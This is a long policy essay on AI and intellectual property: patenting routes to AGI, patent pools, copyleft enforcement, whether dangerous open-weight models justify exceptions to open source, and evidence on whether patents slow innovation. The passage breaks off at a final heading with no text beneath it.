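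The reply is right that an inventor needs no prototype. Alexander Graham Bell received his telephone patent three days before he first transmitted intelligible speech. But the application must meet the enablement requirement, the rule that defeated Amgen's antibody claims. It must teach the public enough to make and use the invention without "undue experimentation" (quoted in Masur and Ouellette 2025, *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*). Courts consider, among other things, how much guidance the application gives, whether it includes working examples and how predictable the field is. Untested ideas in machine learning do badly on all of these, because many methods that look promising on paper fail in a large model.

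For example, suppose an activist's patent claims every training method in which a model writes its own exercises, and a laboratory later succeeds with such a method. The laboratory could testify that its engineers needed a year and $50 million of computing to make it work, which would be good evidence that the patent had not taught anyone how to do it. A claim to one precise method would be easier to enable, but the laboratory's method would probably be different.

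An application must also show that the inventor possessed the invention when filing. Rao and Hopfinger (2026) ask in *Disclosing the undisclosable* how anyone can show this for a neural network whose workings even its maker does not clearly understand. Someone who has never trained the network would find this even harder.

Patent offices nevertheless grant many weak patents. *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* (Rai, 2025) argues that American law still lets people patent half-formed ideas early, so speculators who file first can get the patent and careful researchers can lose their chance at one. In Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), Rai complains that an idea can pass because it "doesn't defy the laws of physics". Her evidence comes from drugs that companies discovered with AI. She and Janet Freilich found that only 23% of firms built around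 AI had tested on animals before obtaining a patent, compared with 47% of traditional firms. This is only indirect evidence about patents on AI methods, but the same office examines both kinds of patent.

A small experiment suggests that filing patents in bulk could become cheap. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how three researchers asked AI tools, including ChatGPT-4o, to write patent descriptions for two existing technologies and two hypothetical ones. Nothing the tools produced for the hypothetical technologies would work, but the descriptions were often good enough to satisfy the scrutiny that examiners apply.

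Today's models are far more capable than ChatGPT-4o and might write descriptions that work. The plan would still fail, because each enforceable patent would publish instructions for the capability that the activist wanted to suppress. Activists could avoid contributing to progress only by keeping the descriptions vague, and a court is likely to reject vague descriptions.

Rai wants patent law to require reliability, meaning good scientific grounds for believing that an invention will work. The Stanford researchers propose that inventors either implement at least some version of an invention before filing or meet stricter disclosure rules. Either reform would largely end scattershot filing. Without such a reform, an activist could probably collect many patents and frighten start-ups that can't afford a trial, though the companies that build the most capable models can afford one.

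Untested filings can also invalidate other people's patents. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit upheld the cancellation of two gene-editing patents because of an earlier, abandoned application whose examples nobody had carried out, according to Briefly's *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*. Rai sees this as a threat to careful research. The problem for an activist is that everyone is free to use a published method that nobody can patent.

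### A patent pool with conditions

Calvin and Leung describe how AI companies could use patents to influence what others do with AI, but they do not suggest delaying it. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another and often offer them to outsiders as a package. Samsung, Toshiba and other companies did this for the DVD, so that manufacturers could get the licences they needed in one place.

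AI developers could put their patents into such a pool and agree on standards for how people may use them. The pool would license its patents only to those who promised to keep the standards, and could require the same promise from its members. Calvin and Leung write of "ethical principles" and use autonomous weapons as their example, but members could also require safety tests before anyone releases a powerful model. A company that broke its promise would lose its licence, and the pool's members could sue it for infringement.

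The paper offers this as one plausible future among several and warns that companies which jointly refuse to license could violate antitrust law. It also gives a reason for optimism, which is that developers will find it easier to agree if the industry ends up with only a few large ones.

A patent pool has power only over companies that need its patents. Google could contribute hundreds, but some of those are already available to anyone who runs code it released under Apache 2.0, and OpenAI and Anthropic have few. In the example of autonomous weapons, refusing a licence would not stop the Pentagon, because the American government and its authorised contractors can use patented inventions without permission.

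Licence conditions can be unpopular with people who have no bad intentions. Calvin and Leung mention that Facebook tried to attach one to React, its popular software for building web pages. Users would have lost their licence if they sued Facebook over patents. Facebook dropped the condition after programmers protested.

### Copyleft with an enforcer

*Leveraging IP for AI governance* (Schmit, Doerr and Wagner, *Science*, 2023) proposes a scheme that combines copyleft licensing with patent trolling. The scheme, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), covers intellectual property in general and relies more on licences for AI models and data than on patents.

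The developers of AI models and training datasets would hold the rights at first. They would let everyone use their work under a licence with ethical conditions, and anyone who built on it would have to pass on the same conditions. *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, an Undark essay by Schmit and Wagner, gives examples of conditions a licence might include, such as assessing and disclosing risks, labelling deepfakes, and reporting any bias that users discover. A licence with these conditions would not count as open source.

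Normally the owner of the rights has to enforce a licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which discusses licences that forbid harmful uses, warns that owners who use them must be prepared to go to court. Under CAITE, each developer would instead give a single "quasi-governmental" body the power to enforce the licence. The body could fine offenders, issue warnings, recall harmful models and data, and reward people who reported violations. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good" because, like a patent troll, it would collect rights from many owners and use them against offenders.

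A community that includes AI developers and people affected by AI would write the rules and revise them as new dangers appeared. The essay does not specify who would sit on the enforcement body or where it would be based. It predicts that developers would join because those who stayed out would lose access to a growing stock of shared models and data. That might persuade a start-up, but a company with the best models and its own data would lose much less by staying out.

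Using private rights in this way is also legally difficult, because American courts do not let an owner transfer only the right to sue. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against Righthaven, a company that acquired newspaper copyrights to sue websites, because the newspapers' owner had in effect given it nothing but that right. Developers would therefore have to transfer real ownership or an exclusive licence to the enforcement body. The Free Software Foundation asks contributors to some of its programs to do this, but a company might hesitate to do it with a valuable model.

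The fines are another problem, because a private body can't impose them the way a government agency can. It could make payments a term of the licence, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum well beyond a reasonable estimate of the harm. Copyright law allows substantial damages without proof of loss, but it may not protect model weights. A legislature could solve these problems by giving the body official powers, but CAITE would then lose its main advantage over ordinary regulation.

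Schmit and Wagner expect CAITE to work alongside government regulators, who might take compliance with it into account. Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, likewise think their own copyleft licence for AI needs additional regulation, because people can misuse open models directly. Crouch (2024) is more sceptical, and argues that intellectual property can guide how companies innovate but is poorly suited to regulating them directly. A reader of *How to troll for good* feared that the enforcer would be powerless against the technology giants and would drive only start-ups out of business.

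### Aims, owners and money

The proposals differ most in what they require of developers. An activist who wants delay has to refuse to grant licences, whereas a patent pool or CAITE works only if many people accept licences.

| Proposal | Aim | Who owns the rights | Who pays | Most likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patenting every route to AGI | Delay until AGI is safe | The activists | Not specified | Methods that nobody foresaw |
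| Patent trolling | Delay, and deterrence through the threat of lawsuits | Activist inventors or a nonprofit | Donors, perhaps helped by settlements | Laboratories that use the methods in secret |
| Patent pool | Conditions of use | AI companies | Probably the members | Developers who do not need the patents |
| CAITE | Conditions of use, with fines as a deterrent | Developers, who pass on the power to enforce | Not specified, apart from fines | Doubtful rights in models, and too few members |

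In a campaign for delay, buying patents costs far less than litigation. At the 2020 fees that Calvin and Leung list, a small organisation would have paid $6,300 to keep one American patent in force for its full term, or $6.3 million for a thousand. The person who changed the 2025 author's mind thought that a patent troll would preferably have hundreds of millions of dollars before it began to influence the laboratories. Its opponents could spend more. In 2011 Google bought Motorola for $12 billion, mainly for its smartphone patents, according to market analysts.

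The same reply suggested that a troll could start with less and grow by winning or settling cases. But a company that settles a patent suit normally gets a licence in return, so a troll funded by settlements would be selling permission to do what it wanted to prevent. A campaign for delay would therefore need donors willing to pay for years of lawsuits and turn down every settlement offer.

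## Whether dangerous capabilities justify an exception to open source

People who feared advanced AI disagreed about open source long before anyone could download a capable model. Around 2010, members of LessWrong argued over whether a project to build AGI should publish its source code. One member thought this would be disastrous because outsiders with the code of a nearly finished system could run it as well as inspect it. Each group would then decide for itself whether it was safe to start, and the hastiest group would run it first. This member preferred to let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place, without taking copies, but feared that even this would attract spies.

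Another member replied that there would be a race whether or not the participants shared code, and that sharing would stop any one group from getting far ahead. Users of an open program can also fork it (start their own version) if its makers mistreat them, as the LibreOffice developers had just done because they feared what Oracle would do to their project. The opponent answered that forking helps people who lack good software, but not people under attack from somebody else's software. The defender thought it helps them too, because anyone running a good AI can better anticipate attacks and build defences, whereas the victims of a secret system on someone else's server have nothing comparable.

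The opponent also listed four things that would all have to be true for openness to prevent a bad organisation from gaining a lasting advantage, with a probability for each:

- No AGI improves itself so quickly that it leaves the others behind (40%).
- No bad organisation combines the shared code with secret improvements of its own (20%).
- Competing AIs keep each other in a stable balance at every stage (5%).
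- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (50%).

If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.2%. The numbers were guesses, and the result is so low largely because of the 0.05 for a stable balance. The defender rejected most of the analysis, but thought it even more likely than the opponent did that some organisations would keep their code secret. This weakens the case for openness, because a group that takes everyone's code and publishes none of its own could gain the lead that sharing was supposed to prevent.

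### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) favoured openness in the near term, mainly because free code and published research spread useful techniques at little cost. He allowed exceptions for particular harmful applications, such as code for autonomous weapons. But he pointed out that most basic AI research has no single application. An exception for weapons code would therefore not cover a learning method that works equally well in medicine and in warfare.

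His main worry was the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together. Suppose the safety controls for a finished system take another six months to build. A developer with a two-year lead can build them and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead may lose to a rival that skips them. The chance that someone skips them also rises with the number of developers. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two developers and 64% with twenty.

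Bostrom also used a simple model, which he called unrealistic, to show how openness helps small groups. Building the system requires k separate ideas, and a group has a probability p of finding each one in the time available. Its chance of finding them all is

pᵏ

Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If the system needs five ideas and nobody publishes, the team succeeds about 10% of the time and the lone researcher less than once in 100,000 attempts. If others have already published four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 9.5%. Publication therefore makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a reckless individual could build the system.

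He did not think that one answer fitted everything a developer might publish:

- Developers should share safety methods, as long as this does not reveal too much else.
- Openness about goals and governance is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners.
- Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race.
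- Openness about science and code costs little while advanced AI is far off, because the knowledge would spread anyway, but could be dangerous near the end.

The advice on science and code suggests that a project could start open and close later. Bostrom saw the drawback that a developer who can close at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, began with openness in its name but later went about five years without releasing an open language model, until August 2025.

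### Restriction, tiers or openness by default

Bostrom wrote mostly about ideas and code, but downloadable weights give the recipient a finished system. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts that open source had done much more good than harm so far, but argues that some models of the near future would be too risky to release, "at least not initially". It defines extreme risks as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and says that 2023 models arguably did not yet pose the worst of these risks.

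Seger and colleagues argued mainly that AI models differ from ordinary software. When programmers publish ordinary code, defenders usually gain more than attackers, because many people look for faults and a fix is often simple. A fault in a model takes more time and money to study and may have no simple fix. Attackers can also remove the model's safeguards or train it to do new harmful things. Seger and colleagues recommended releasing such models in stages and giving researchers and auditors controlled access.

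Özcan and colleagues developed this into a system of tiers, in which stronger evidence that a model is safe allows developers to release it more openly. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank limit access to approved users. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. The download tier depends on every approved user keeping the weights secure, since a single leak would make them public. Özcan and colleagues also concede that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier.

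AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If only a few companies offer the best models, everyone else will have to rent an essential technology that they cannot inspect or adapt. Users of open weights can look for hidden faults, keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to local needs. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

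The article also argues that others besides model developers can guard against misuse. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix vulnerable software, and companies that synthesise DNA can control what they sell. The article further claims that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is now the weakest part of its case, because it describes the models of August 2025, and both open and closed models have since become much more capable.

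These proposals differ most over who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues call for credible evidence of safety before a release, while AI Frontiers calls for confident evidence of danger before a restriction. Evidence of danger may come too late, because nobody can withdraw a released model. But no developer can provide complete evidence of safety, since that would require testing everything that strangers might later train the model to do.

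The dispute became much more prominent in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, asked the American government in a joint letter to leave open weights unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

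Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights as a category. He proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian states, stopping large-scale copying of American models and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of such scrutiny, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if rules slowed its open competitors. Some of the signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models.

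The American government did not impose a ban. In August it planned to exempt lower-cost open models from a voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers some work, but nobody can recall an open model if a later test finds a problem.

### How far open models are behind

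*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models using an index that rates models from different years on the same scale. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

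The gap grows until the next open release, then suddenly shrinks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier releases do not show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months. These figures understate the time since a capability first existed, because companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

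General scores are also an imperfect guide to danger. The research group Epoch AI rates models separately on cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October newsletter). If that gap stays the same and no other developer withholds its models, a company that withholds a model because it is good at breaking into computers can expect an equally capable one to become public in about half a year.

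### Forbidding others and declining to share

A patent on a training method lets its owner forbid everyone else to use the method, including people who worked it out independently. A company that keeps its weights private still leaves others free to train a similar model, if they know how and can afford the computers. Someone who thinks nobody should own an algorithm can therefore want developers to withhold dangerous weights without making an exception to that principle. The principle limits what people may forbid others to do, but does not oblige them to give anything away. Stallman objects that software patents restrict what everyone may do on their own computer, but this objection does not apply to a file that its maker never shared.

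People who oppose patents for obstructing later inventors should count secrecy as a harm too, because nobody can build on weights they cannot obtain. They may still accept secrecy for a model that could help to kill many people, but they would have to weigh the consequences case by case.

A commitment to open source can also go beyond opposition to patents. The GPL, the main copyleft licence, lets people modify a program and use it privately without publishing anything. But Stallman objects to programs that people can use only through someone else's server, such as closed chatbots, because the users then have no control over their own computing. Someone who agrees with him could favour withholding a dangerous model only by making an exception to the principle of users' control.

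Companies that withhold their weights may also try to restrict what others do with their models' outputs. Anthropic, for example, asks for measures against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology for Kimi K3. Such a restriction is still narrower than a patent, because a rival may train a similar model without those outputs.

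A law against releasing dangerous weights would restrict people much more, because it would stop developers from sharing their own work. Supporters of open source would clearly have to make an exception to open source to accept it. The table compares four ways of restricting a model or method.

| Measure | Who faces a restriction | Does a critic of software patents need an exception? | Does a supporter of open source need one? |
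|---|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps its weights private | Nobody, though others go without the weights | No | Only if they believe in a duty to share |
| A developer releases weights but prohibits some uses | People who use those weights | No, since others may build their own model | Yes |
| A government forbids the release of certain weights | Every developer of such a model | Not if the objection is only to private ownership of ideas | Yes |
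| A patent owner forbids the use of a training method | Everyone who uses the method, however they found it | Yes | Yes, if it stops people from using or sharing open code |

### Licences that prohibit harmful uses

Publishing the weights under a behavioural-use licence, which permits everything except a list of harmful uses, does not meet the Open Source Definition, however sensible the list is. The definition, which Mozilla reproduces, has ten points. The fifth rules out discrimination against persons or groups, so the licence cannot ban use by a particular army. The sixth rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, so it cannot ban designing weapons. CAITE, the proposal for a shared licence with its own enforcement body, would fail for the same reason.

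The rule against restricting how people use a program has practical advantages. A large program contains code from many contributors, and if each had a list of prohibited uses, every user would have to obey all of them. Contributors also disagree about what is harmful. One might prohibit work for arms makers, and another might prohibit work for abortion clinics. The GPL does not let people who pass on a program add such restrictions, so nobody could legally distribute GPL code combined with code under a licence that contains them. Open-source licences do contain conditions, such as clauses that end a patent licence when the licensee sues, but these apply whatever people use the program for.

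Supporters of behavioural-use licences can reply that the definition dates from the 1990s, when no free program could help a beginner make a biological weapon. That is a good reason to reconsider the rule for models with such a capability, but only if the licences would stop people who want to misuse the models. The limited evidence on enforcement is discouraging. Meta, for example, is not known to have sued anyone over Chinese military researchers' alleged use of its models.

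A developer usually can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, so it may never learn that someone has breached the licence. If it does, the offender may be anonymous or abroad. Someone planning a mass killing already risks life in prison and will not be deterred by a claim for damages. Licences are more useful against companies with lawyers and a reputation, which tend to comply. They could discourage a firm from selling a surveillance product based on the model, for example, but they are a poor reason to release a model that could help terrorists.

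### Conditions for an exception

An exception for all powerful models would abolish open weights at the frontier, so a defensible exception would have to be much narrower. It could require that the possible harm is severe, that releasing the weights would add to the risk, that withholding them would work, that no milder measure would be enough, and that somebody regularly reviews the decision.

#### Severity

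Seger and colleagues' definition of extreme risk is a reasonable threshold. It excludes spam, cheating in exams and offensive text, so the missing toxicity test would not have justified withholding WizardLM 2. Severity also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. By contrast, a software company can often fix a new flaw within days or weeks, though many users are slow to install the fix.

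#### Added risk

Defenders of open models often insist on marginal risk, the difference that a release makes:

added risk = chance of harm with the release − chance of harm without it

The added risk from releasing a model is the chance of a catastrophic attack with the release minus the chance without it. If the chance is 1% a year without the release and 1.5% with it, the added risk is half a percentage point. The estimate without the release should account for everything attackers can already use, such as textbooks, search engines, older open models and closed models they can trick. If an equally capable model is already public, the added risk is close to zero. The calculation should also count any help the release gives defenders, which could make the added risk negative.

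Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it can be misleading over a series of them. If the original risk is 1%, ten releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point will double it, even though each may look harmless compared with the one before. Governments should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but developers can test what a model adds, for instance by comparing how far beginners get with and without the model on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. The test has to include versions the developer has fine-tuned for misuse, because otherwise it mostly measures safeguards that any user can remove.

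#### Effectiveness

Withholding a model achieves little if someone else soon releases an equivalent one. In an example from Özcan and colleagues, Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's openly available R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but DeepSeek had no obligation to check.

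If a release adds Δ to the yearly risk and a comparable open model will appear after t years, withholding prevents roughly

Δ × t

If the added risk is half a percentage point a year, a three-month delay reduces the total risk by about an eighth of a percentage point, and a delay of six and a half months reduces it by slightly more than a quarter. These figures leave out what defenders do with the extra time. In cybersecurity they may achieve a lot, because they can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. In biology, a defence may take years to develop, so a few months will seldom be enough. Biological weapons are therefore the best reason for an exception, but they are also where one company acting alone can do the least. A lasting restriction would need the cooperation of every developer able to build such a model, including those in China.

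Governments could try to limit who can build dangerous models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Once a model's weights are public, controls on the file itself can do little. Controls on chips could delay the training of the next model, but they would also hinder developers with harmless aims.

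#### Milder measures

Before withholding a whole model, a developer could leave dangerous material such as virology methods out of the training data, or try to make the model unlearn it. Researchers are also working on safeguards that still work after fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues consider unlearning and these safeguards promising but immature, and point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. Measures outside the model, such as stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, don't restrict open release and also work against people who don't use AI.

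A required test before release is another mild measure with support on both sides. Amodei wants one for all sufficiently capable models. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but would, if necessary, accept independent evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish. The two will probably disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Unless the test can prevent a release, it only provides a warning, and if it can, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

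#### Review

A developer can't take back a model after releasing it, so there is reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because users lose the model's benefits in the meantime and a company may get used to having no open competitors. Seger and colleagues expected that some models would become safe to release as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved.

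Companies that profit from a restriction should not be the only ones deciding whether to extend it. An independent body could set an expiry date and require new evidence for each extension. It should also end the restriction early if an equally dangerous model becomes freely available, because keeping the weights private would then protect hardly anyone.

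## Whether patents slow a technology down

Critics of software patents complain that patents hold programmers back, and people who want to use patents to slow AI hope that they do. If patents barely affect how fast a technology develops, part of the critics' complaint is wrong, and patents would not work as a way to slow AI.

In economic theory, patents can either speed up or slow down later work. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, describe a case in which a patent can speed it up. Suppose an improvement is worth $10 million and costs $9 million to develop. Two firms could develop it, but only one will end up owning it. A firm working alone would gain $1 million. If both try, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose $4 million. In the model, each firm therefore goes ahead only 20% of the time, and there is a 64% chance that neither does.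 The owner of a patent on the underlying technology could solve this problem by licensing only one firm, which would then have no rival. But the owner may not know what the improvement is worth and may ask for too much, as in Bessen and Maskin's model, and then nobody develops it.

### Patents that judges struck down

Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is misleading, because a promising invention is more likely both to have a patent and to attract further research. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the Federal Circuit, where a computer picks three for each patent appeal. Some judges voted to invalidate patents far more often than others, with rates ranging from 24% to 76% of cases.

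Suppose three judges voted to invalidate patents in 30%, 40% and 50% of their other cases. A majority of them would vote to strike down a patent about 35% of the time. For three judges with rates of 60%, 60% and 70%, the figure would be about 70%. Because panels are assigned to cases at random, the researchers could separate the effect of the ruling from the quality of the invention.

The study covers 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008, of which 39% invalidated at least one claim. It measures later innovation by how often other owners' patents cited the disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. An invalid patent is still prior art, so applicants have to cite it just as they would a valid one.

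Striking down a patent increased later citations to it by about 50% on average. The effect appeared only after two years, which suggests that firms were starting new projects and not just reacting to news of the ruling. Striking down a patent more than 15 years old made almost no difference.

The results varied greatly by field. Citations rose by an estimated 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics, and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. The researchers found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. They derived these figures from whether each field's products combine many patented parts and how widely ownership of its patents is spread. When they estimated each field separately, the effect held up in computers but not in electronics.

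Software has both features, as Stallman's argument that one program can contain thousands of ideas suggests. AI probably does too, since even Samsung, the largest filer, accounts for only a small share of American AI patents.

The effect also depended on firm size, which matters more for anyone who wants patents to slow AI down. Nearly all the extra citations came from small firms (fewer than five recent patents) building on patents that had belonged to large firms (more than 102). Citations rose by about 520% for this combination, while the effect for other combinations was small and statistically insignificant. Large firms can usually settle a dispute by trading patents, but small firms have nothing to trade. If the same is true of AI, patents will mostly hold back start-ups rather than the companies that build the most capable models.

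Citations are an imperfect measure, so Galasso and Schankerman also counted clinical trials of drugs and requests to approve new medical devices. The results agreed with those from citations, with a clear effect for devices and none for drugs. A bigger limitation is that the patents in the study were unusually valuable. Only about one in 2,000 of the patents that the American patent office granted between 1980 and 1999 reached a Federal Circuit ruling on validity. The judges also removed patents on inventions that already existed, so the study can't show how many of them people would have made without the prospect of a patent.

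### Genes and trolls

Studies of human genes give conflicting results. Celera, a private company, raced a public project to sequence the human genome. It held rights over the genes it sequenced first until the public project had sequenced them too, which took up to two years. Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these rights reduced scientific research and product development on those genes. Galasso and Schankerman put the reduction at roughly 20–40%, both in this study and in an earlier one of biomedical papers whose findings were patented.

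Williams later reached a different result for gene patents, working with Bhaven Sampat. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with all unpatented genes would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared genes in granted applications with genes in refused ones. They also used the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so whether a gene is patented depends partly on chance. Ouellette (2015) highlights this second method in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Neither approach showed that gene patents had any important effect on later work.

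One possible reason for the difference is that Celera controlled access to its data by contract, whereas patents make gene sequences public and researchers often ignore the patents. AI companies keep their weights and training methods private, which is closer to what Celera did than to patenting. The gene studies therefore suggest that secrecy may hold back later research more than patents do.

The patent results conflict less than they seem to. Galasso and Schankerman studied patents valuable enough to fight over in an appeals court, and even most of these had no measurable effect. Sampat and Williams studied ordinary patents in one field. A typical patent probably slows nobody down, but a few strong ones slow some firms a lot when their owners enforce them.

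Cohen, Gurun and Kominers found in *Patent Trolls* (2019) that firms substantially reduced their innovative activity after settling with a troll or losing to one in court. They found no sign that trolls passed much of the money to the original inventors, or that innovation rose in the industries where trolls are most active. Part of the decline in firms' innovation may have other causes, because a firm that is already losing interest in a technology may be more willing to settle. They also found that trolls tend to target firms with cash, which makes AI companies with billions of dollars from investors natural targets. But a settlement that forces a medium-sized firm to cut research may be a minor expense for one of these companies.

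Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2014), in *Patent Holdup*, doubt that such disputes harm the public much. Using prices to measure innovation, they found that it had rarely been faster than in the industries that reformers describe as victims of patent holders. AI now looks like another example, since its prices are falling very fast while the number of AI patents grows. This is good evidence that patents have not halted these industries, but patents could still have slowed progress by, say, a tenth, and prices alone would not show it.

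### The Wright brothers and the aircraft pool

People on both sides of the patent debate often cite the early history of flight. The Wright brothers worked out how to keep an aeroplane level from side to side by twisting its wings in opposite directions, as they had seen gliding birds do. They flew with this system in 1903. Their patent, granted in 1906, covered any system that moved the outer edges of the two wings in opposite directions.

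Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder, used hinged flaps on the wings instead. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), the Wrights sued him in 1909, arguing that their patent covered flaps too, and won in 1914. Wilbur Wright had died by then. Curtiss hired the lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against a patent on the car, slightly changed how a pilot controlled the flaps, and so forced Orville Wright's company to start the case again. Orville sold the company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, kept demanding money from other manufacturers.

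In December 1916, Wright-Martin announced that it would charge manufacturers 5% of their revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum made no difference to a firm with sales of $200,000, but a firm with sales of $40,000 would have had to pay a quarter of its revenue.

When the United States was about to enter the First World War, its government wanted aircraft. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* describes how officials promised manufacturers large orders if they pooled their patents, and threatened to take the patents if they did not. The manufacturers gave in during the summer of 1917. Each member could use the others' patents for a fee of $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Wright-Martin and Curtiss each eventually collected $2 million, the maximum allowed.

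*After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (Conversable Economist, 2015) quotes a review by the historian Tom Crouch, who found "little solid evidence" that the patent suits had seriously affected American aviation. The traditional account is that the patent fight crippled the industry until the government stepped in. The United States had certainly fallen behind. Crouch writes that American airmen who fought in the war flew aircraft designed in Europe, apart from some naval flying boats.

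Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, go further and accuse the government of inventing the hold-up problem to get patents cheaply. Katznelson also disputed Bessen and Meurer's figures on the cost of patent suits. *Patent Wars Sidebar* summarises the pair's evidence that production, investment and patenting were all rising before 1917. Their own summary, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), adds that the Wrights never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing, and that he built the country's leading aircraft business.

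Katznelson and Howells argue that the traditional account rests on two unsupported government letters. Matt Levy, a former lawyer for a technology industry association, found that this was wrong. In *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015), he cites a December 1916 report on the demand for $10,000, in which the *New York Times* warned in a subheading that many firms might have to close. He also quotes a 1914 newspaper that called American aviation "dormant" since Orville's victory.

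Levy shows that Wright-Martin's threat was real and that people in the industry feared it. But it came less than four months before the United States entered the war, too late to explain why Europe was already ahead. The suits against Curtiss began earlier, but he kept building aircraft throughout. Europe's heavy military spending is a more convincing explanation for its lead. The patent probably discouraged some small manufacturers, which would fit Galasso and Schankerman's results, but the evidence does not show that it held back American aviation as a whole.

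Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that the pool itself did harm, because patenting fell and aircraft sales hardly grew in the following decade, but the end of the war would have hurt sales anyway. Lampe and Moser (2012) also found a substantial decline in patenting after firms in 20 industries formed pools in the 1930s. But fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions, because pool members often have to share their patents for little or nothing and so have less reason to patent what they invent.

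Aviation provides a cleaner test. In 1926 Congress gave manufacturers stronger rights over new airframe designs but did not change the protection for engines. *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2022) found that innovation in airframes increased while innovation in engines slowed. Stronger rights over one part of a technology can thus speed up innovation in that part and slow it in another part that depends on it.

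### The delay from one blocked technique

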